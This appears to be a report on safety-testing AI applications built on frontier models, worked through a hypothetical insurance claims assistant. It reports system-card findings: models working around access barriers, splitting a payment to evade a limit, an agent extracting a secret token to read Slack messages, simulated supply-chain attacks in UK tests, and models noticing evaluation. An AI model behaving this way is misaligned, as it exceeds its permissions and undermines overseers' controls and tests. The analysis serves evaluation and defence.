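# Evaluating AI applications built on frontier models with retrieval, tools and credentials

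## What is added to a model to make an application?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Few companies train such models. Most organisations that use one either pay for access through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) or download the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), then build their own product around it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), describes the model as the engine and the application as the complete product. The company that trains the model is the model developer, and the organisation that builds on it or puts the result into service is the deployer.

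This split makes safety testing harder. A developer tests its model before release and reports the results in a system card, the document that accompanies the release. The deployer then adds instructions, documents, tools and passwords, and deploys a product that the developer never tested. Some of the developer's results will still hold for that product and some won't. To tell which, evaluators need to know fairly concretely what the deployer added.

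A consumer chatbot is a simple application built on a large language model, which takes in text and extends it one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The company behind the chatbot puts its own instructions ahead of the user's question, filters both the user's text and the model's replies, and supplies the chat window. An AI agent adds more to the model. As Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* explains, people give the model a goal and the means to act on it, such as a web browser, credentials or access to outside services. The model's output then determines which steps the agent takes, and in what order.

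### One request, from email to payment

A hypothetical claims assistant for an insurer, built from common components, calls a frontier model through an API. It can search the insurer's policy documents and emails from customers, look up claims, send email and issue payments. It does all this through a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person.

A customer emails her insurer that a pipe has burst in her kitchen. She gives her claim number and asks whether her policy covers the ruined floor and when she will be paid. An integration, here a standing connection to the insurer's mailbox, passes the email to the scaffold. The scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is the software around the model, and most of it is conventional code.

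The scaffold first assembles the model's input. The insurer's instructions go at the top. They tell the model to handle only household claims, quote the policy wording, pay nothing that an adjuster has not approved, and pay nothing above £1,000 without a human's agreement. A list of tools follows, each with a name, a description in plain English and the fields it needs. The payment tool might need a claim number, an amount and an account reference. The customer's email comes next, in the same stretch of text as the insurer's instructions. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, because a sender can hide instructions in an email and the model may follow them.

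The model's training did not include this customer's policy, so the scaffold also runs a search, a step called retrieval. The insurer has already split its policy documents into passages and indexed them, commonly by turning each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. The scaffold converts the customer's question the same way, finds the few passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the model's input. If the search returns the 2023 wording and the customer bought the 2025 one, the answer will be based on the wrong contract, however good the model is.

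The scaffold sends all of this to the API as one block. The model first returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the claim-lookup tool and fills in the claim number. The call is only text, so the scaffold has to carry out the lookup. It checks the call against the insurer's rules, runs it with the service account's credential, and gets back the record, which shows that an adjuster has approved £640 for the floor and the insurer has not yet paid.

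The scaffold calls the model again. The model retains nothing from the first call, so the input has to include everything from before, followed by the claim record. The second output is a call to the payment tool for £640. That is under the limit, so the scaffold runs it, and the payment system returns a reference number. The third output is a call to the email tool containing a reply to the customer. A filter checks the reply for other people's personal details, and the email goes out.

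The customer sees one email, but the trace, the full record of the run, contains a search, three model calls and three actions in other systems.

The model will usually follow the £1,000 limit if it is written in the instructions, but a limit enforced by the scaffold's code or the service account's permissions applies whatever the model produces. If an insurer writes the limit only into the instructions, the assistant can pay out as much as the service account can.

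The insurer could also have fixed the order of steps in code (look up, check, pay, reply) and used the model only to read the email and draft the answer. Singapore AISI separates agents with a predefined workflow from open-ended ones, which may reach the right result by a route that nobody planned. Because both count as applications built on the same model, this report uses "configuration" to mean one exact combination of model version, settings, instructions, scaffold, tools, permissions and filters. Raising the payment limit or moving to a newer version of the model changes the configuration.

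The additions also change the consequences of an error. Models sometimes hallucinate, stating falsehoods confidently. Singapore AISI notes that a general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. A system that can act can also process the wrong refund, claim to have done something it has not done, or exceed its permitted limits. The claims assistant, for example, can misread a policy clause and make a mistaken bank transfer as a result.

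### Who supplies which part

More than one organisation makes the claims assistant. The table shows how the work is typically divided when the insurer builds the application itself on a model it reaches through an API.

| Part | Supplier | Who can see inside it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | The developer; the insurer sees inputs, outputs and published documents | The developer; the insurer picks a version and settings |
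| Servers that run the model | Model developer or a cloud host | The host | The host |
| Instructions, scaffold, filters | Insurer, sometimes with bought-in software | The insurer, except for closed parts of bought-in software | The insurer and its software vendors |
| Policy documents and search index | Insurer | The insurer | The insurer |
| Claims, email and payment tools | Tool vendors and the insurer's IT department | The vendor sees the code; the insurer sees descriptions, inputs and results | The vendor; the insurer sets some options |
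| Service account and its permissions | Insurer | The insurer | The insurer |
| Incoming emails | Customers, and anyone else who has the address | The insurer | The sender |

No single party can see the whole application. The developer's or host's servers receive the tool descriptions and the customer's email with every request, but the contract determines whether any employee may read them, and the request does not include the service account's permissions. The insurer knows those permissions but can't inspect the model's weights or training data. The insurer also doesn't control when developers retire model versions or vendors change what their tools return. If the insurer downloads an open-weight model instead, it can run the model on its own machines and even retrain it, which gives it much of the control in the first two rows.

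The scaffold varies most. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, which summarises a Bank of England article of September 2026 on AI for cyber defence, lists the options as internally developed scaffolds, vendors' platforms, managed services and open-source components. Firms in that field say they get more value from the technical and operational environment around the model than from the model itself, though this is their own impression and concerns usefulness more than safety. Combining ready-made and custom parts seems to be common. In *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey by Anthropic, which sells models, 47% of organisations combined off-the-shelf agents with custom parts, 21% relied entirely on ready-made agents and 20% built their own.

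*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the parties along such a chain into producers, providers, partners, deployers, users and affected entities. Here the model developer is a producer, the cloud host is a provider, and a contractor that connects the pieces is a partner. A claims handler who works with the assistant is a user. The customer is both a user and an affected entity, because she writes to the assistant and gains or loses depending on what it pays. Statutes use their own categories, which do not match these exactly.

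Deployers often accept limits on what they can see of the systems they buy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulators, surveyed firms in 2026 about the AI they use. Only 24% claimed to understand their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's safety assurances, according to a Chinese news report on the survey (凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). These answers are self-reported, and firms have little reason to understate how well they understand what they bought.

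### How common such applications are

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. It defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, 22% said so, essentially the same as a year earlier.

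The sample probably over-represents keen users of AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly, whereas *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data, found that 18% of US firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Firm size explains part of the gap, as the Census figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

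Insurers' use of AI is less advanced than in the invented example. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, received answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage, and they relied heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on pre-trained models. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) adds that 38% used retrieval, but only 84 of the 957 reported uses involved agents. Chatbots that give customers information about claims are already in use.

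Few financial firms plan to take the further step of letting agents issue payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire in the UK regulators' survey had deployed agents, but cautions that the results describe those firms and not the sector. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to do things like initiate payments or execute trades, even counting planned deployments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Without its payment tool, the claims assistant would be much more like what firms run today.

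### What a test can measure

A model evaluation tests a model in a configuration the tester chose, rather than in that of any particular application. An application evaluation tests the whole application, with the same or nearly the same configuration and conditions as when people use it.

No model evaluation tests a model by itself. Even a multiple-choice exam needs a prompt and some settings. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software projects, needs a scaffold that can open files and run code. A developer's evaluation may therefore include tools, even elaborate ones, and still be a model evaluation, because it does not test the model with the insurer's tools and permissions.

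Xia and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, using an example from driving. A good score for the model that recognises objects during parking does not establish that the car is safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. For the claims assistant, a model evaluation might put a thousand insurance questions to the model through the API. An application evaluation would use the insurer's own instructions, filters and limits, together with a copy of the mailbox, a claims database of invented customers, and a payment system that records transfers without making them. Singapore AISI similarly recommends that testers access the application the way real users do, use faithful copies of the tools and filters, and isolate the test enough that it cannot disturb live systems.

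Either kind of test can ask about capability, propensity or reliability, and a result about one of them says rather little about the others.

Capability is what a system can do, such as whether the assistant can work out the right payment when a policy has an excess, a cap on flooring and a deduction for wear. To test this, a tester gives the assistant good instructions and several attempts, and a single clean success is informative. Xia and colleagues include unplanned capabilities, some of them dangerous. They also distinguish a system's capability from its model's, because tools and guardrails can add capabilities or remove them.

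Reliability is how often the system does the job correctly. Suppose the assistant gets this sort of claim right with probability $p$, independently each time. Over $k$ attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$ and every time with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.7$ and $k = 5$, these probabilities are 99.8% and 17%. A tester could therefore truthfully report that the assistant is capable of settling these claims, even though the insurer would pay the wrong amount on three in ten of them.

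Propensity is what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways. Live Science reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested agents on cybersecurity tasks and found that they took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The researchers had not explicitly asked for any of these actions. The rate is specific to those tasks, some of which had faults that blocked the intended route, and some agents that met an obstacle looked for a way round it. The rate might be much lower in an application where agents seldom get stuck, and higher in one with a badly configured tool.

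In the claims assistant, the same visible mistake can be a matter of reliability or of propensity. Suppose the payment log shows two transfers of £640 to one customer. The insurer may have owed her £640, and the model repeated the call after the payment tool timed out. That is a reliability problem, because the model failed to do the job correctly. Or the insurer may have owed her £1,280, and the model split the sum in two after the scaffold refused the payment for exceeding the £1,000 limit. That is a propensity to work around controls. The two problems need different fixes, and the insurer needs the trace to know which one it has.

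## What do system cards and product documents report?

Until the claims assistant has produced its own traces, the insurer can rely only on other companies' documents. The model developer publishes a system card, and the makers of ready-made agents may publish information about their products. One of the newest and longest cards is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out on 3 September with the company's most capable broadly released model. OpenAI has since revised it several times, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test and once to add an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra.

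### Tests for a release decision

Much of a system card supports the decision whether to release a model and with what safeguards. OpenAI defines levels of dangerous capability in its Preparedness Framework and tests new models against them in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, at the lower "High" level for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. After an internal safety group made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI wanted them to cover both attackers who use the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

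For a decision like this, testers try to get the best performance they can from the model. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, the scaffold from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and up to 64 subagents, which are further instances of a model that take on parts of a task. They asked it to break into a widely used browser. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They had Astra adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Even so, OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, because other prompts, further training or a different scaffold could produce stronger results.

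One biology test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and experts' consensus answers score 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. That adjustment is sensible if the concern is what the model knows, since an attacker might get past the refusals. A vaccine company building a laboratory assistant on Astra would care more about the 63%, because refusals wouldn't help its staff.

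Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its conclusions are often comparative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, and concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already judged very low. It found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and had no new worrying alignment properties. The comparison is a fair argument for releasing Opus 5, but an insurer can't use it to decide whether either model should issue payments.

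### Tests that resemble ordinary work

System cards also cover many topics that matter to ordinary deployers. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 had sections on computer use (operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard), prompt injection and the malicious use of coding agents. By February 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also covered honesty and users' wellbeing. The Astra card reports on factual errors, health advice and protections for teenagers. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, contributed prompt-injection attacks on coding, tool use and computer use.

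Another group of tests in the Astra card used a setup fairly similar to the claims assistant. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project-management and sales software. The testers deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but left a safe way to finish each one. They ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user for approval.

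| Outcome | Confirmation policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | No | 3.4% | 18.8% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Any misaligned outcome | Yes | 3.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Unauthorised transaction | No | 6.8% | 38.0% | 24.6% | 33.5% |
| Unauthorised transaction | Yes | 4.3% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 5.3% |

Astra did best in both configurations, which is useful to a deployer choosing between these models, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the instructions. Without the policy, Terra made unauthorised transactions more than three times as often as Astra, but the two were almost level when the policy was included. For this kind of error, adding the policy to Terra helped about as much as switching to Astra.

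OpenAI gives users the policy by default. An insurer that writes its own instructions may also need to write its own version of the policy. It would then have to decide whom the assistant should ask for approval, because the customer can't authorise her own payment and there may be no employee watching the mailbox. The insurer shouldn't treat 4.3% as a forecast of its own error rate, because OpenAI chose tasks where mistakes were likely.

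A related test looks for behaviour like the split payment, in which the assistant got round the £1,000 limit by making two transfers. Each run begins just after the model meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and testers check whether it looks for a way around it. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for one in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI says its system-level controls would plausibly stop many of these attempts. The insurer would need similar controls in its own scaffold.

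OpenAI also ran something close to an application evaluation on its own application, Codex. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both Astra and Sol produce that turn with Codex's real scaffold and instructions. Another language model simulated the tools' replies, and a monitor graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) as serious. In one of Astra's flagged runs, an employee had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, even though it had about half as many serious flags.

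These rates are much lower than those in the workplace tests, partly because the tasks came from normal use and were not designed to make the model fail. The rates still come from work by software engineers at an AI company, and OpenAI treats them as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour but did not regard them as substantial evidence either way, both because of these mentions and because it had only three days for testing. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test 9.6% of the time, and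 its advantage over Sol remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model's reasoning did so.

### Which safeguards were on

OpenAI switches different safeguards on and off for different tests, so the Astra card contains results for many configurations of one model.

| Test in the Astra card | What the model worked on | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests from real use | Conversations | System-level safeguards off |
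| Users under 18 | Conversations | Under-18 protections on |
| Jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat refusals) | Fixed prompts, and attackers who adapt over several turns | Production safeguards off |
| Reaction to barriers | Office tasks, just after an access error or similar warning | System-level safeguards off |
| Unintended actions at work | Email, browser, sales and other software | Confirmation policy off, then on |
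| False claims about finished work | Coding tasks | Standard instructions from OpenAI's own products removed |
| SecureBio's biology capability tests | Questions and multi-step tasks | Production classifiers off |

The classifiers in the table are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Results obtained with them off probably overstate the risk to someone using ChatGPT. For a deployer that uses the model through an API, some results may overstate the risk and others may not. For example, OpenAI tested for false claims about finished work without the instructions that it includes in all its own products to prevent such claims. The insurer's assistant is not an OpenAI product, so unless the insurer writes equivalent instructions, this result may match the assistant's behavior better than a result with OpenAI's instructions would.

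Other protections do reach deployers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short companion to the card, the company checks all tool-using external traffic to Astra for signs of misalignment, using a monitor that can read the model's raw reasoning. Deployers may get much less information, since Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the API omitted up to 80% of the reasoning summaries during long simulated cyberattacks. If the same happened in ordinary use, the insurer's traces would often show what the assistant did without any account of why.

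Because of the model's powerful capabilities, Anthropic released it in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 as a separate form. One of Fable's safeguards, which concerns the development of frontier language models, makes the system fall back to an Opus model, so a deployer that calls Fable can get another model's answer. Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers the 5.1 versions of both and reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations.

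Buyers can easily rely on a score that doesn't apply to the product they would use. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note by the consultancy Futurum Group, points out that OpenAI's launch table compares Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 and other models but takes some of the Claude cybersecurity scores from Mythos, which runs with fewer classifiers, and mentions this only in a footnote. The scores are a reasonable guide to what the underlying model can do, but Fable's classifiers may block some of the same work when it is deployed.

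### A test of a version that customers did not get

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra for unsanctioned attacks, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. It gave the model a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools and websites, so Astra could not reach a real system. Although the challenge did not call for attacks on outsiders, in some runs Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting a component that other software depends on. It created fake identities, made useful contributions to an open-source project to gain the developers' trust, and then submitted malicious code.

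On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

Evaluators normally turn the classifiers off in this sort of test. In an earlier round of cyber tests, agents took unsanctioned actions on the real internet. UK AISI explained afterwards that it disables classifiers to measure a model's maximum capability, and that these conditions do not reflect how the public gets the models. OpenAI gives the same reason for disabling them in that round. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers at launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

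The 29.2% figure does not predict how often a customer's application will attack someone. The classifiers would probably block some of these runs, and few applications give a model a hacking challenge that it keeps failing. Astra's reasoning also often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. UK AISI does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

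The result still matters to deployers because it concerns propensity as well as capability. If a model tends to go beyond its task when the permitted route fails, a claims assistant built on it could make a payment that nobody approved. A cyber classifier is designed to detect hacking, so it can't be relied on to stop such a payment. Whether the tendency carries over from hacking challenges to insurance claims is an open question, which the insurer can settle only by testing the assistant.

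The details in the Astra card are more useful to a deployer than the headline rate. In the runs OpenAI describes, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. (The 12% rate in the first group is well below 29.2%, perhaps because the two publications cover different versions of the test.) Clearer instructions, which are the deployer's job to write, therefore cut the rate about thirtyfold. Two runs still went out of scope, which is a reason to put important limits in code or permissions as well.

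Astra often asked the user for permission before acting (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). An assistant that works from a mailbox will see many such messages.

### What product makers publish

Model developers leave much of the advice on building applications to other documents. Anthropic's summary page for Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, refers readers to the system card for capabilities, to a usage policy for acceptable uses and to developer documentation for integration. Makers of finished agents know which tools, permissions and filters they have added, so they could report tests of the whole product, but few do so publicly.

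Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. The agents were 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that mainly operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers worked from websites, manuals, papers, policies and demonstrations, and did not test the agents.

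Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), and for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%). Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The entries deliberately cover facts about the agent and leave out those about its model. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an agent with blank safety entries may well have used a model that had a long system card.

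The makers of the other 26 agents may have tested them for safety without publishing the results. The index uses "none found" where the researchers saw no public information and "none" only for confirmed absence. A company might share results only with customers under contract, or withhold them to avoid helping attackers, as OpenAI does with parts of its internal report on Astra's safeguards. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but fewer than a quarter responded, and only four made substantive comments. A company with good unpublished results could easily have mentioned them, so the silence counts slightly against the makers, though companies ignore academic surveys for many reasons.

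The index also covers only general-purpose products that anyone can use with little setup. It leaves out agents that a company builds for its own use and agents for a single field, so it would exclude the claims assistant for both reasons. Public documentation for such applications is probably even sparser, because their owners have no outside buyers to persuade. An insurer that buys an agent can at least ask the vendor for its test results before signing.

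### Documents for downloaded models

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines gets no monitoring from the developer, and no classifiers unless it installs them. It therefore depends more on the model's documentation. This is usually a model card, a page describing the model on the site that hosts the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main such site, in January 2026.

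Almost all the models (498) had a card, and 376 had some safety-specific content. Only 106 cards referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer prohibits. Alibaba has published such a policy for its Qwen models, but their cards and licences do not mention it, so a deployer could easily miss it. The amount of safety material depended mostly on the developer, with Meta and Google providing more and Qwen less. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation.

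The researchers measured safety coverage partly by searching for keywords related to topics such as information security and bias. This method can overstate coverage, because a card can contain the right words without describing any test. Chae and colleagues similarly complain that cards often warn that a model may produce harmful content without explaining how it was tested, what went wrong or which kinds of attack weaken its safeguards. A deployer can't reproduce the result behind such a warning or compare it with its own use.

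They also object that cards seldom disclose how other models were used to train the one described. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model's judgements to teach it which answers are better. The new model may then inherit the other model's refusal patterns and blind spots. An insurer that switched open models to avoid a weakness could find the same weakness in the replacement.

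Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card with three main parts. The first would list the models and synthetic data used to build the new model, the second would trace where its alignment training came from, and the third would report safety tests in enough detail for others to use. They want developers to combine the card with a standard use policy and with licences written for open-weight models, because common software licences such as Apache 2.0 grant broad rights that conflict with restrictions on use.

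The third part would help an insurer most, because the insurer could rerun the developer's tests on the claims assistant and compare the results. It would need to repeat the tests after any fine-tuning (further training on its own data), since the developer's card describes the weights before that training.

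## Do results measured on a model hold in an application?

An insurer that reruns a model developer's tests on its own claims assistant may well get different results. Some researchers would say the insurer should expect this, because a developer cannot measure safety by testing only the model.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In their March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety is meaningful only if it specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The text is harmless without the file, which the model that wrote the email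 has no access to. A developer could therefore reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it. He argues that working out which is which takes care, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

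Phishing is a strong example for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, while AI-generated child sexual abuse material supports O'Keefe's. This material is harmful however it is used, so a model can refuse to produce it without any context, and a developer's refusal test should be informative about almost any application that uses the same weights. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and list this as one of their exceptions. They also say that training models to refuse is not useless, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

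The essay originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented, so this harm depends on context just as phishing does. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the essay but still think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nude images, because the loss of legitimate uses is tolerable, which it would not be if models refused to write any emails. O'Keefe seems to be right that a safeguard in the model can be worth having even when the harm depends on context, if it doesn't block too much else.

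The essay is mostly about misuse. According to the essay, its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection, and studying models makes sense for harms such as wrong legal or medical advice. The claims assistant's most likely failures are of these kinds. Whether a £640 payment is correct depends on a claim record that the model developer has never seen, but if the model tends to misread exclusion clauses, the insurer's assistant inherits that tendency. How much else it inherits is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the type of result the developer reported.

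### What a single result implies

OpenAI called its results for Astra a lower bound, and the same holds for any capability test. A model's score in one configuration shows only that its best achievable score across all configurations is at least that high. A success proves that the model has the capability in at least one configuration, but a failure is weaker evidence that it has the capability in none, because a better scaffold might succeed. That evidence gets stronger as testers try more scaffolds, tools and attempts without success.

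A capability result is better evidence of the risks a model poses than of what people can rely on it to do. An attacker can choose the configuration, so if a developer gets the model to complete a task even once in the laboratory, anyone with similar access may be able to do the same. The insurer's claims assistant has a single configuration, and the developer's success in a different one does not establish that the assistant can do the same task.

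A rate of bad behaviour is an average over the inputs in the test:

$$R = \sum_x D(x)\, r(x, c)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the share of inputs of type $x$, and $r(x,c)$ is the chance of bad behaviour on such an input in configuration $c$. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model looks for a way round a control in 20% of runs after an access error and in 0.1% of other runs. A test in which every run starts with an access error gives a rate of 20%. In an application where one email in a hundred leads to such an error, the rate is about 0.3%. The insurer can correct for this difference in inputs if it knows roughly how often its assistant meets each type. But its own instructions and tools may also change $r$, and it can find out only by testing its own configuration.

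In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write behaviour in use as $B = f(M, S, C)$, a function of the model, the scaffolding and the context, which includes the users, the task and the oversight. They imagine two clinics that use the same model to answer a question about a drug interaction. One passes the question straight to the model. The other has a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both clinics, although the second is clearly more careful.

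The argument is valid, but it establishes less than the paper's title might suggest to a deployer. It shows that $M$ does not determine $B$, but $B$ could still vary very little across the scaffolds that people actually build. In that case, a model-level score would still be a good estimate, so one has to check how much scores vary across those scaffolds.

### One model on two harnesses

Results measured on a model can change a lot in an application. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's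 hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Adapter, come from different effort settings. The gap is nearly as large when both run at maximum effort (62.7% and 98.6%). Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Adapter than its best Standard score. The best Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

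Somebody who saw only the Standard column could have wrongly concluded that a large part of the benchmark was beyond Astra. OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's harness retained its reasoning and compacted the conversation.

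Journalists then compared results from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The outlet admits it printed the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, about eight times Sol's score. Comparing the models on the same harness therefore gave a fair idea of which was better, though neither score was a good guide to what the model could do elsewhere.

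A deployer can lose performance in the same way if its scaffold discards the model's reasoning between steps. The loss is probably much smaller for an insurance claim that takes three model calls than for a long game. ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, and a scaffold that helps a model remember what it was doing won't necessarily change how biased, truthful or obliging it is.

### Safety scores inside scaffolds

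*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured those properties directly by testing the February 2026 versions of six models on four benchmarks. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. BBQ contains questions that invite social stereotypes, and for some of them the right answer is that the passage doesn't give the answer. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests while answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. The fourth benchmark measures sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with an opinion because the user holds it.

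Every model received the 2,617 questions in four ways:

- Direct: one API call containing the question.
- ReAct: a loop in which the model reasons, may call a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds.
- Multi-agent: a second instance of the model criticises the first one's answer for safety and accuracy, and the first may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls (the workers) answer them, and a last call (the reducer) combines the answers.

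That makes 62,808 runs. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them and analysed the remaining 60,112. Most of the excluded runs were sycophancy runs for which a provider had served the wrong version of Gemini, so the sycophancy results cover five models.

On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe by the benchmarks' definitions, compared with 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent, and both scaffolds passed that test. Under map-reduce, 68.6% of answers were safe, 7.3 points lower than for direct answers (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or roughly one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

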